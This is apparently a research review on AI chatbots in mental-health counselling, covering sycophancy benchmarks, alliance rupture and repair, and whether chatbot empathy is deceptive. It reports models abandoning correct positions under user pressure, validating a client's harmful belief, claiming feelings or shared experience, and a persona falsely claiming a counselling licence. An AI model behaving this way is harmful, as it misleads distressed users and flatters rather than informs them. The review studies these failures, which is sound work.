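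When sycophancy appears in training also depends on what researchers count as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. Even the models trained only to predict text shifted towards wrong answers suggested in the question. These models mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," but every model with further training gave way more often.

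This pattern would be especially harmful in counselling, where a client may repeat a claim over several messages. A chatbot might first say that it cannot know what the man's sister intended, then later agree that she planned it all, only because he insists. But Yao and colleagues tested single-letter answers from fairly small models, so their results are only weak evidence of how a larger model would handle a family quarrel.

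### Measurements on recent models

Sycophancy scores are hard to compare because tests penalise different things. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that *ELEPHANT* and SycEval, a test of agreement on facts, ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on *ELEPHANT*. *ELEPHANT* counts emotional validation as sycophancy, so a counsellor who told the man that his feeling made sense would score as more sycophantic.

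Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score agreement and validation separately. In their test, a simulated user talks to a chatbot for five messages, following a plan but adapting to the chatbot's replies. In 390 scenarios, the user pushes for unwarranted agreement, praise or help. Another 110 scenarios test whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves decisions to the user. A judge model then reads the whole conversation.

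With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios, most often by abandoning a sound position under pressure. Seven of the models rarely failed to acknowledge feelings, doing so in 5.5% or less of the validation scenarios, but Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, failed 26.4% of them.

Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the scenarios to be difficult and preferred versions that another model had already failed, so these percentages do not show how often the models fail in everyday use. Comparing the same model under different system prompts is more informative.

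| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy failures | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation failures | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy failures | GPT-6 Astra: validation failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Puts accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Asks for accuracy and proportionate warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

Telling the models to put accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it made them much more likely to ignore or misdescribe what the user had shared. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of that increase. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a model can disagree with a belief and acknowledge the feeling behind it, at least when someone tells it how.

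A user's distress need not make a model more agreeable. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared how six commercial models responded when emotional users wanted approval for premature decisions. Only Claude Opus became more cautious with distressed users. In one conversation, it declined to say "good choice" and asked whether the user wanted to go somewhere new or to escape from where they were. It also suggested that they might just want someone to agree because they were exhausted.

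However, information about the user can increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the message raised it by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Saved notes that help a chatbot remember someone's circumstances may similarly make it less likely to disagree with them.

### When agreement helps

People do not necessarily follow sycophantic advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up making more similar choices if they had used the chatbot than if they had not, apparently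 because it also gave them useful information.

A deliberately more sycophantic version weakened this effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. These results give good reason to doubt that every agreeable reply distorts someone's judgement. But the participants were making choices in an experiment, and someone who is distressed and wants reassurance may be less able to discount a flattering answer.

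Clinicians also see a use for agreement. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, interviewed 22 mental health experts about models' replies in strained conversations. One said that sycophancy helps when the client needs validation in the moment. Another was comfortable with agreement as long as the chatbot also challenged the client somewhat as the conversation developed. A third saw a problem when it "just keeps agreeing" and the conversation goes nowhere. Others warned that constant agreement leaves a client's thinking unchallenged, encourages avoidance, or can strain the relationship.

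These are professional opinions, and the study did not measure client outcomes. They help explain why a reply that is right in the second message can be wrong by the twentieth. Early on, the man needs to know that someone understands how trapped he feels, and arguing about his sister's motives might end the conversation. If he still says an hour later that she planned everything, a counsellor might ask how she would describe the same phone call.

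## Noticing and repairing a strained relationship

Asking the man how his sister would describe the phone call is risky. He might write, "So you're on her side," or he might write, "Sure, you're probably right," and give one-word answers from then on. Either reply suggests a rupture, or strain, in the alliance.

The accusation is a confrontation rupture, in which the client moves against the counsellor or their work together, often by complaining or rejecting a suggestion. The empty agreement is a withdrawal rupture, in which the client moves away from the counsellor or the work, typically by giving short answers, changing the subject or complying without conviction.

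A client's withdrawal is easy to miss because it can look like cooperation. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* describes clients who become more polite, more compliant or emotionally flatter after they feel misunderstood. A chatbot that treats "Sure, you're probably right" as real agreement will continue with the same approach.

Therapists used to describe such moments as the client's resistance. Clinical accounts now describe them as strains that both people contribute to, according to *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The man may be quick to hear criticism, but the counsellor also chose that moment to bring up his sister's point of view.

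The counsellor's next reply can make things worse in two opposite ways. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of a counselling method called motivational interviewing, includes instructions for a language model to act out both. One flawed counsellor warmly gives in and drops the subject, and the other argues, corrects and warns. The first would agree with the man that his sister planned everything, which is sycophancy, and the second would tell him to be fair to her. The study reports that training counsellor models on preferences can make them more attuned but less persistent in pursuing the goal.

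### Repair and outcome

Ruptures occur in every type of therapy and with therapists of all skill levels. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, pooled four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures were associated with worse outcomes, with a correlation of −0.21. In one of the four studies, of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, ruptures late in treatment were associated with worse symptoms but better relationships with others. That sample was too small to support much of a conclusion, but the result is a reason not to treat every rupture as a bad sign.

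Patients who repair a rupture with their therapist tend to have better outcomes than those who do not. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) pooled 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29 between repair and good outcome (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47). If outcomes in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a patient who had repaired a rupture would do better than one who had not about two times in three. An earlier meta-analysis of three studies with 148 patients found a correlation of 0.24, according to *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*.

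As with the alliance itself, these correlations don't show that repair causes recovery, because a patient who can say what is wrong may find both easier. One test is to train some therapists in repair and see whether their patients do better. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* pooled six such studies and found a correlation of 0.11, which was not significant. The confidence interval was −0.09 to 0.30, so training might do nothing or might be quite useful. It is reasonable to want chatbots that repair well, but too early to assume that teaching them to do so would make clients better.

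### The Rupture Resolution Rating System

Researchers often identify ruptures with the Rupture Resolution Rating System, a manual for observers who watch recorded sessions. It lists seven signs of withdrawal and seven of confrontation. A client who withdraws may give minimal replies, speak in abstractions, tell stories that avoid the subject, deny an obvious feeling, defer to the therapist, show an emotion that does not match the story, or sink into self-criticism or hopelessness. A client who confronts the therapist may reject what the therapist offers, defend themselves against perceived criticism, try to control or pressure the therapist, or complain about the therapist, the activities, the arrangements (such as the schedule) or the progress.

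A short answer counts as a sign of strain only if it serves to shut down the therapist's attempt to engage the client, so the observer has to judge its function in that conversation.

The manual also lists ten ways therapists try to repair a rupture. The examples below are invented replies to the man who has just written, "So you're on her side."

| Repair strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear up a misunderstanding | "I was asking how she might tell it. I didn't mean that she's right." |
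| Change the task or goal | "Let's leave your sister for now. What do you most need to sort out this week?" |
| Explain the reason for a task | "I asked because you'll have to talk to her soon, and it may help to guess what she'll say." |
| Invite the client to talk about the counsellor or the therapy | "What was it like when I asked that?" |
| Acknowledge the counsellor's own part | "I went to her side of it before I had properly heard yours." |
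| Share the counsellor's own experience of the exchange | "I notice I've been feeling some pressure to find you an answer." |
| Link the rupture to a pattern between client and counsellor | "Something similar happened when I asked about your wife. Do my questions sound like criticism?" |
| Link it to the client's other relationships | "Do you often end up having to defend yourself in your family?" |
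| Validate the client's guardedness | "It makes sense to be wary when everyone seems to have a view on this." |
| Redirect the client | "Can we go back to the moment when she rang?" |

Some repair strategies address the immediate problem so that the work can continue, while others invite discussion of the relationship itself. The choice depends partly on timing. In a study by Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), clinicians generally rated attempts to change the client, such as pointing out patterns of thought or behaviour, as less effective during a rupture but effective in later sessions. The therapist might therefore do better to save the question about the man's family for a later session. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists the core strategies as inviting the client to discuss the problem, exploring and validating the client's experience of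 it, and accepting at least part of the responsibility. The therapist may have to set aside the session's plan for a while to do this.

### Recognising ruptures in scripted conversations

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published a direct comparison of models and clinicians, from the same study as the interviews about sycophancy. They wrote 21 scenarios, each a conversation of about five turns between a user and a chatbot. Fourteen contained one sign from the manual, and the other seven combined two.

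Seventeen of the 22 experts were psychologists, social workers or counsellors, and the other five were doctoral students in clinical programmes. Each expert worked through seven scenarios in a video call of about an hour. For each one, they said what kind of rupture it showed, described how they would respond, and rated replies by ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.

Lee and colleagues grouped the manual's 14 signs into six categories, such as disengagement and dissatisfaction. All three models matched the reference category in every scenario, while the experts matched it in 73.4% of their answers (113 of 154). When the exact sign had to match, Gemini was right in all 21 scenarios, Claude in 20 and ChatGPT in 19, while the experts were right in 55.8% of their answers.

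The test favoured the models because Lee and colleagues adapted the scenarios from the manual, took the correct answers from it, and put its definitions in the models' prompt. Much of the task was therefore matching a text to the definition it had been written to illustrate. Experts who knew the manual's concepts at least moderately well matched the reference category 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the other experts. Years of clinical experience made no clear difference. In one scenario, the reference answer was that the client was defending themselves, but all seven experts who saw it chose "minimal response", so the reference answer may be wrong.

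Some of the experts' disagreement came from doubts that a clinician should have. In one scenario, a woman describes a fight with her sister as funny and adds smiley faces. One expert gave the reference answer, that her cheerfulness didn't fit the story, but another pointed out that she might be using "funny" sarcastically. In another scenario, a third expert said that the client's short answers might just be how that client talks.

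The models tended to quote a phrase and match it to a category without mentioning any uncertainty. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that the models relied on surface cues. That may be right, but the prompt limited the models to one sentence of explanation per label and no other comment, which discouraged them from expressing doubt.

### How clinicians rated the models' repairs

The models did less well at deciding what to say next. Each had to choose one of the ten strategies and write the chatbot's next message in one sentence. The experts' 462 ratings of these messages averaged 2.99 on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 5. Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88. The overall difference between the models was not quite statistically significant, and no model did best in every scenario.

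The most common complaint was that the replies moved too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it. In one scenario, the client wanted to explain some background but got repeated requests for a plan to do something twice a week. The clinicians in Eubanks and colleagues' study preferred to save this kind of intervention for later.

Experts also objected to replies that guessed at feelings. One said that a reply "just kind of assumes that this person's in a lot of pain", and two others warned that such guesses might be far off. Many replies sounded scripted, and experts compared them to a flow chart and to "a robot trying to be a therapist". One said the repair looks frantic if the chatbot responds only after the client complains that it isn't genuine.

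Several experts were nevertheless pleasantly surprised. They thought the replies were a reasonable first step after a rupture, usually acknowledging what had happened and validating the client's reaction. Some said nothing they had read seemed risky or likely to make the rupture worse. One liked a reply in which the chatbot said plainly what it could and could not do, and a few found particular messages quite human.

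Lee and colleagues also found that the models used a narrower range of strategies than the experts. ChatGPT validated the client's guardedness in 10 of the 21 scenarios, and in seven it invited the client to discuss the problem. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11. Claude spread its responses across eight of the ten strategies. The experts as a group used all ten, and often described validating the client's reaction, asking an open question, explaining their reasoning and then adjusting. One expert would begin by saying, "I'm noticing something happening between us right now."

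Part of this contrast comes from the study's rules. A model could pick only one strategy per scenario, while an expert could talk freely and the researchers could count several strategies in one answer. The experts' figure also combines 22 people, while each model's figure covers a single system. A fairer comparison would have let the models write at length, or limited the experts to one strategy and one sentence too.

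The one-sentence limit probably also affected the ratings. It is hard to acknowledge a problem, explore it and agree on a change in a single sentence, so some of the complaints about shallow replies are due to the format. The limit is less of an excuse for the hurried solutions and assumed feelings, because one sentence is enough to ask a question.

The average of 2.99 also has no human comparison, because nobody scored the experts' own repairs. Other clinicians might have rated those higher or about the same. The experts knew they were rating a chatbot, and eight of them had a negative view of AI in counselling, while five had a positive view. No clients took part, so nobody could see whether a reply brought a client back into the conversation. The ratings are good evidence that clinicians found these single messages mediocre, but only weak evidence that models repair ruptures worse than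 clinicians do.

### A repair over several turns

Chai and colleagues let the repair continue in ALLY, a simulation they built in which language models play both client and counsellor in a session of cognitive behavioural therapy. The client has a hidden record of how strained the alliance is, and this affects how openly the client talks. The counsellor sees only an intake form, the conversation, its own plan and its notes on the client.

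One simulated client, Marcus, is a 39-year-old who enjoys films but fears that cinema staff will ask him to leave because he goes alone. He also expects anyone who asks about this fear to judge him for having no company. The counsellor, unaware of this expectation, presses him for specific thoughts.

Marcus says that nothing comes to mind and adds, "I guess I'm not explaining it very well." The counsellor tries again, asking about feelings or sensations in his body. He answers, "I don't know. It's probably nothing." His replies are short and self-critical, and a third similar question would probably make them shorter.

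The counsellor instead remarks that Marcus's answers got shorter as it asked about specific thoughts, and asks how that part of the conversation was for him. He says he had started to feel pushed for details after saying it was hard to picture. The counsellor admits it kept asking anyway. Marcus agrees, and says he had begun to feel he had to give it something.

The counsellor then asks what would make its questions more comfortable. Marcus suggests that it ask what he wants to talk about and accept that he may not be sure. The system records this and rewrites the next step of the plan so that Marcus can sketch his fear in his own way instead of giving exact thoughts. The therapeutic technique stays the same because he objected to how the counsellor asked, not to the task.

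This repair took three exchanges and combined several strategies from the manual. The counsellor invited Marcus to talk about the session, acknowledged its own part and adjusted the task. It had help from a separate component that checked for signs of strain before every reply. When this component found a serious rupture, the software paused the plan and set four goals: attend to the change, explore what had felt difficult, acknowledge the counsellor's contribution and agree on a way forward. A general-purpose chatbot may have nothing comparable.

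Twenty licensed therapists found ALLY's ruptures plausible and its repairs largely appropriate. That is encouraging, but a real client may accept an apology and still not come back, whereas the simulated client recovers according to rules. A serious rupture ends once the counsellor has dealt with its cause and spent at least two turns on repair without repeating the offence.

Without such a system, a model may keep a rupture hidden. In one simulated case in *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), GPT-5.4 played the counsellor and responded to the client's vagueness and hesitation with fluent explanations. The client's resistance surfaced at a rate of only 7.14%. The researchers' own system drew more objections, including a complaint that setting three goals sounded like "a lab progress report". This complaint revealed that the client experienced goals and homework as pressure to produce results,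 and led to a conversation about feeling stuck.

The researchers argue that language models acting as judges may prefer GPT's dialogues because those dialogues contain so little friction. The researchers designed the competing system, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The argument is still plausible, because a client who has withdrawn also causes little friction.

### Human counsellors who miss ruptures

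Human counsellors often misjudge the alliance too. In *CARE* (unrelated to the CARE questionnaire), Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied real text counselling on a Chinese platform. After each 50-minute session, client and counsellor separately rated all three parts of the alliance. In 728 sessions rated by both, the counsellors' ratings correlated with the clients' at only 0.30 for goals, 0.30 for tasks and 0.22 for the bond.

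GPT-4o's ratings, based on the transcripts alone, matched the clients' ratings somewhat better, with correlations of 0.43, 0.48 and 0.37. A small model that Li and colleagues trained on clients' ratings, with explanations checked by experts, reached 0.52, 0.50 and 0.46. Software might therefore help a counsellor notice that a client is unhappy, although even the best of these correlations leaves most of the variation unexplained.

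The trained model's mistakes show how it can miss a client's withdrawal in a real session. One client arrived ten minutes late after falling asleep, then apologised and thanked the counsellor for waiting. The model treated this politeness as a sign of mutual respect and predicted a bond rating of 4.25 out of 5, but the client had given 1.25. Another client said that counselling had helped, then gave minimal answers such as "I guess so". The model predicted 4.0 for tasks, but the client had given 1.0. Li and colleagues picked these examples because the model had failed, so they do not show how often it fails, but they suggest that the perfect scores on Lee and colleagues' scripted scenarios may not carry over to real clients.

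Li and colleagues then used their model to estimate clients' ratings across 2,236 sessions. In 300 of these, annotations recorded what the counsellor was trying to do and how the client reacted. Supportive remarks that met a negative reaction were associated with a lower estimated alliance, especially a weaker bond, while challenging remarks that clients received well were associated with a higher one. Unhappy clients may reject any remark, so the support did not necessarily weaken the alliance. But a counsellor whose support gets a cold answer has reason to ask about it before offering more.

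One of the platform's three busiest counsellors had below-average scores for goals, tasks and bond. The model's explanations of this counsellor's worst sessions described mechanical replies, limited empathy, vague suggestions and too many "mm-hmm" messages. When clients expressed dissatisfaction, the counsellor's attempts to repair the relationship mostly failed. Some of these faults closely resemble the ones clinicians found in the chatbots' replies.

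This evidence comes from a software analysis of one counsellor's weakest sessions, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that a chatbot's repairs should be compared with those of the counsellors people can get, as well as with an ideal therapist's. The most useful comparison would have clients rate repairs by both chatbots and human counsellors, which none of these studies did.

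## Statements of care from a system that may feel nothing

A counsellor can help repair a strained session by describing their own experience of it, for example by saying "I notice I've been feeling some pressure to find you an answer." A human counsellor who says this is usually reporting a feeling, but a language model that produces the same sentence may have felt nothing. The same doubt applies to more common phrases, such as "I understand" and "I'm so sorry you're going through this".

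Some clinicians consider statements of care deceptive when they come from software. Another view is that they are a convention, like "Dear" in a letter to a stranger, and mislead nobody. They might also help someone who has nobody else to talk to. Whether they are acceptable depends on what they lead people to believe, and on whether the comfort they bring requires the speaker to mean them.

### Fifteen ethical violations

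*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Brown University, makes the fullest case that a language model's statements of care are deceptive. It compares language models' behaviour with the ethical codes that bind human therapists, chiefly the American Psychological Association's.

From May 2023 to October 2024, Iftikhar observed seven peer counsellors from an online support platform, all trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. The counsellors wrote system prompts that told models to follow this therapy, then took the client's role in 110 test sessions. They met weekly to discuss how the models behaved. The researchers analysed 60 of these discussions but not the sessions, which remained private.

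The researchers also simulated 27 sessions by having a model write its own replies to real clients' messages, taken from public transcripts of sessions with human peer counsellors. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the results. Because the clients' messages were already written, no client reacted to the model's replies.

From the practitioners' comments, Iftikhar and colleagues drew up a list of 15 violations in five themes.

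| Theme | Violations |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly suggesting that clients cause their own problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases such as "I understand" that imply a self; building a false alliance through companionship and self-disclosure |
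| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Leaving people who know little about therapy or AI more exposed to errors; mishandling crises; failing to recognise the limits of its competence; abandoning the client |

Several of these failures, such as long replies and early advice, are familiar from other studies, but the cultural ones are less so. One client from the Global South had broken family rules and was sad to see how much this had hurt their mother. The model replied that the client's worth did not depend on what someone else did or said. One of the psychologists objected that the reply had nothing to do with the client's culture, religion or values.

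In another simulated session, a client wrote that her father behaved as if he wished she had never been born, and that she was a burden. The model replied that the feeling that her father might wish this was "a very significant pain" and a heavy burden to bear. All three psychologists thought the model had made things worse by supporting her belief. They would have expected a therapist to help her question it. One thought the client was out of touch with reality and was inventing scenarios.

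Iftikhar and colleagues classify this as validating an unhealthy belief, not as deceptive empathy. The lines they published seem milder than the psychologists' verdict. The phrase "the feeling that your father might wish" describes a feeling and leaves open whether the belief is true, as good validation should. But the published lines do not include a question about what her father had said or done, and a client can easily take a sympathetic restatement as agreement. The psychologists had also read the whole session, so they may have had good reason to think she was mistaken. The excerpt alone does not rule out that her father really was cruel.

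The study shows what can go wrong but reports no rates. It also has no human comparison, although the same group had compared a model with human peer counsellors in *Therapy as an NLP Task*. The practitioners knew they were assessing software. The models, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, are all outdated, and newer ones may well avoid some of the violations. The peer counsellors came from a single platform, and the three psychologists all lived in one country.

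### Why the practitioners called the empathy deceptive

Newer models could still be accused of deceptive empathy, because the accusation does not depend on how well a model performs. In one simulated session, the client was an only child who had looked after their mother until she died and now kept busy at work to avoid feeling anything. The model wrote "Oh, dear friend. I see you" and said it could "wholeheartedly empathize". One psychologist thought such attempts to build rapport could mislead people.

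A psychologist explained that therapists often connect with clients through small remarks about themselves. If a client hasn't slept, the therapist might say, "I've had some sleepless nights myself." Iftikhar and colleagues argue that a model has no self to refer to, so any such remark from it is bound to deceive. On this argument, a developer could train a model to talk less or ask about a client's culture, but no training could make it honest for the model to say "I understand."

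The practitioners also worried about what they called a pseudo-therapeutic alliance. They expected that warm phrases and invented self-disclosure would eventually lead some people to see the chatbot as a true companion and depend on it emotionally. The study did not follow any users, so it could not test this prediction.

The objections to chatbots' replies are hard to satisfy all at once. When a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed, one model said that it was really sorry but could not provide the help the client needed, and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. A psychologist called this rejection and abandonment, and wanted the chatbot to give a crisis number "with empathy and compassion". But if the chatbot expressed compassion by saying "I feel for you", that would count as deceptive empathy.

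A chatbot could avoid claiming to have feelings by talking only about the client, as in "Days like this sound very lonely." *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* similarly argues that a system can acknowledge distress without presenting itself as a clinician with feelings.

### What "I understand" leads people to believe

The argument that the phrase is deceptive can be set out in four steps:

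1. "I understand how painful this is" tells the client that the speaker has grasped their pain and perhaps shares it.
2. A language model does neither.
3. Presenting a false statement as true to someone who is likely to believe it is deception.
4. Therefore, a company whose chatbot makes this statement is deceiving its users.

The second step requires more certainty about models than anyone can have at present. No accepted test shows whether a model feels anything, and a model's own statements are poor evidence. A company still has no good grounds for letting its product claim to share someone's grief, and the uncertainty is not much of a defence.

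People who regard a chatbot's "I'm sorry" as a convention would deny that it deceives, because a statement deceives only if someone believes it. Few patients would call a tired doctor's routine "I'm sorry to hear that" a lie. Someone who knows they are typing to software may likewise take "I'm sorry" to mean only that the program has registered bad news.

This defence works better for some phrases than for others. Branch and Covaci (2026), in *Who Cares?*, had GPT-5.2 answer the same messages in a warm and a neutral style. One message came from an imagined user who had not slept for days, thought everyone would be better off without them, and asked the chatbot to stay. Both replies included advice to seek human help. The warm one also included the sentence "I can stay with you in this conversation", which Branch and Covaci read as an implied promise of company that the system cannot keep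 once the session ends. They argue that warmth raises expectations about what a system will do, and that the risk comes from the gap between those expectations and what it can do. They did not test how users reacted.

Common phrases differ in how much they claim and in whether a client can check the claim.

| Phrase | What it claims | Whether the client can check |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting." | Something about the client | Yes, and the client can correct it |
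| "I understand." | That the model has grasped what the client means | Yes, if the model goes on to say what it has understood |
| "I feel your pain." | That the model has a feeling | No |
| "I've had sleepless nights myself." | That the model has a past like a person's | Most users would know it is false |
| "I'll always be here for you." | That the service will continue | Only by relying on it |

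"I understand" can therefore be false simply because the speaker has misunderstood, which happens to human counsellors too.

The defence also depends on users knowing what kind of help they are getting. Ethicists call it a therapeutic misconception when volunteers in medical research mistake a study's procedures for treatment tailored to them. With chatbots, the misconception is mistaking a conversation with software for therapy. Iftikhar and colleagues do not use the term, but they warn that people may overestimate the role these systems can play.

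One example is a persona on the Character.AI platform named "Therapist", which claimed to be a licensed counsellor trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. A small notice at the bottom of the page told users to treat everything the persona said as fiction. The persona had held more than 40 million conversations, and nobody knows how many users believed its claim. One peer counsellor said that a model still made quite a few mistakes, but that they knew enough to redirect it. Many distressed users could not do this. Disclosure rules require that users be told they are talking to software, but they may still not know how that differs from therapy.

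### Whether empathy requires feeling or effort

Even if nobody is deceived, a model's sympathy may be worth less than a person's. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends this view in the 2024 paper she wrote with Rubin and Arnon and another colleague. Her argument is about what empathy costs:

1. People have limited time, attention and emotional energy, so they are selective about whom they empathise with.
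2. Receiving someone's empathy therefore shows that one matters to that person.
3. A model's reply costs it nothing, and it would respond just as warmly to anyone else.
4. Its reply therefore cannot show that the recipient matters.

One could reply that therapists also respond warmly to whoever books an appointment, and they charge for it. Perry could answer that a therapist still gives the client an hour that could have gone to someone else.

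Another reply is that recipients can see only signs of effort in the text. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had people read replies accurately labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. Readers thought ChatGPT's replies had taken more effort, by 0.61 and 0.78 points on a five-point scale in the first two studies. They also felt more heard when they perceived more effort. This suggests that a model can give people the impression of effort that Perry considers valuable. But if that impression is false, it also strengthens the case that the replies deceive.

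*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) summarises an objection from Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather that emotional empathy requires experiencing the other person's emotions, which an AI system cannot do. On their view, better engineering will not give AI emotional empathy. Shteynberg and colleagues also hold that current models neither understand nor share people's feelings.

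If empathy by definition includes feeling, and models feel nothing, then models cannot empathise. Their replies may still help, because clients' ratings of their therapist's empathy predict how well they do, and a client can perceive empathy that the therapist does not feel. Critics can fairly respond that this evidence comes from human therapists, who usually felt some of the concern they expressed. Nobody knows whether the correlation would hold without that concern.

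### Trust in another mind

In *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025) give a more specific reason to think that a mind matters. They draw on mentalisation theory, which concerns how people make sense of their own and others' thoughts and feelings. Their central concept is epistemic trust, a willingness to learn from what another person says because that person seems genuine and reliable.

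In their account, people normally protect themselves by being wary of what others tell them, and people with a history of neglect or abuse are often much too wary. A client who feels that the therapist has truly understood their story takes this as a sign that the therapist is trustworthy and interested in them. The client becomes less guarded, considers new ways of seeing themselves and others, and tries these out with people outside therapy. If those people respond well, the change may last. The argument about AI then runs:

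1. Lasting change in therapy depends on epistemic trust, which must carry over to other relationships.
2. This trust develops between two minds, each trying to understand the other.
3. A conversation with a language model involves only one.
4. Such a conversation is therefore unlikely to produce the same lasting change.

Yirmiya and Fonagy apply the same reasoning to repair. When a therapist misunderstands a client and makes amends, the client learns that a relationship can survive a misunderstanding. They regard a model's misunderstanding as a mechanical error, so the client doesn't learn this when it is corrected. In the simulated session with Marcus, the counsellor admitted that it had kept pressing him for details. In their view, a real client might find the session easier afterwards but would learn little about trusting people.

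Yirmiya and Fonagy worry that users have no reason to wonder how a chatbot formed its view of them, as they might with a therapist, and may accept its answers as they would a calculator's. The danger is greater for people with trauma, who can be deeply mistrustful in some situations and far too trusting in others. Yirmiya and Fonagy suggest that a chatbot should show how confident it is in each answer, so that users have a reason to question it.

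The second premise is the weakest. Yirmiya and Fonagy define epistemic trust by how the client perceives the source, and they cite research in which telling people that an AI had benevolent motives increased their trust in it. If perception is what matters, a model that seems to understand might start the same process. They reply that real trust also has a moral side, because a therapist can be committed to a client and take responsibility. That reply addresses whether a client ought to trust a model, but it does not show that a client who does will fail to change.

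The evidence for their account of therapy is still thin, and they call the supporting analyses of therapy sessions preliminary. They also concede that simulated understanding may have some value of its own. Imagining a mind behind the replies might even give people practice in thinking about minds. They leave open whether this practice would be enough for real psychological growth.

### The case for empathy from any source

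Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, takes a more favourable view. Inzlicht, in *In praise of empathic AI*, describes a paper he wrote with Paul Bloom, Daryl Cameron and Jason D'Cruz on where such systems might help and where they might do harm. The four had previously disagreed about the nature and limits of empathy. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht describe the reasoning behind this view, which starts from the recipient:

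1. People who seek support benefit from feeling heard and comforted.
2. Other people often fail to provide this, because empathy is tiring and they give it more readily to those close to them.
3. A language model can make people feel heard at any hour, and it does not get tired.
4. Models can therefore do good, especially for people who lack human support.

Critics can question whether models are fairer than people. Iftikhar and colleagues cite a study in which models' replies showed less empathy towards Black users than towards any other group. Because a model can run without rest, it could spread such a bias very widely.

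The first premise is also incomplete, because a reply can make someone feel heard even when it misunderstands or flatters them. The man whose mother is moving in might feel understood by a chatbot that blamed his sister.

The two sides are closer in practice than their arguments suggest. Perry and her colleagues accept that AI can help people who mainly want coping strategies or information, but expect it to do worse for those who want someone to care about them. They add that people mostly call crisis lines to have someone to talk to. Inzlicht and colleagues do not claim that a model's empathy is real. The two sides disagree mainly about the case of someone who wants to matter to another person but has only a chatbot.

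### Identical replies labelled human or AI

Researchers can test part of this dispute by showing people the same text and changing only its stated source. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, including Perry, 2025) reports the largest set of such experiments, nine studies with 6,282 participants.

In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some that another participant would reply and others that an AI would. After 60 seconds, everyone received a reply written by GPT-4. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic than those who believed an AI had. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, according to Zhao (2025), who repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* With a difference that size, a randomly chosen person from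 the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time.

Rubin, Li and colleagues found the same pattern with different reply lengths, delays and models. Participants also rated supposedly human replies lower when they suspected the writer had used AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, likewise found that readers rated advice labelled as written jointly by a human and an AI no more empathetic than advice labelled as written by AI alone.

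Festor and colleagues obtained weaker results with relationship advice. They selected the 50 texts by people and the 50 by GPT-4 that earlier readers had thought most human. In their first experiment, the label made no significant difference, but the researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the participants, who could not remember it afterwards. In the second, they repeated the label on every page with an icon of a person or a robot, and found two differences.

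| Experiment | Participants analysed | Advantage of the "human" label |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin, Li and colleagues, first study | 725 | 0.34 standard deviations for empathy |
| Zhao | 272 | 0.47 for empathy |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | 1,050, in three groups | 0.27 for empathy |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 641 | Not significant on any measure |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | 0.21 for emotional empathy and 0.26 for overall quality; not significant for cognitive or motivational empathy |

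Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence for a bias against AI is limited, but this conclusion depends partly on their strict threshold for significance (P < 0.01). In the first experiment, both kinds of text received lower average ratings on all four measures when labelled as AI than when labelled as human, and the effect on overall quality would have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. A small bias therefore seems likely, at least when readers notice the label.

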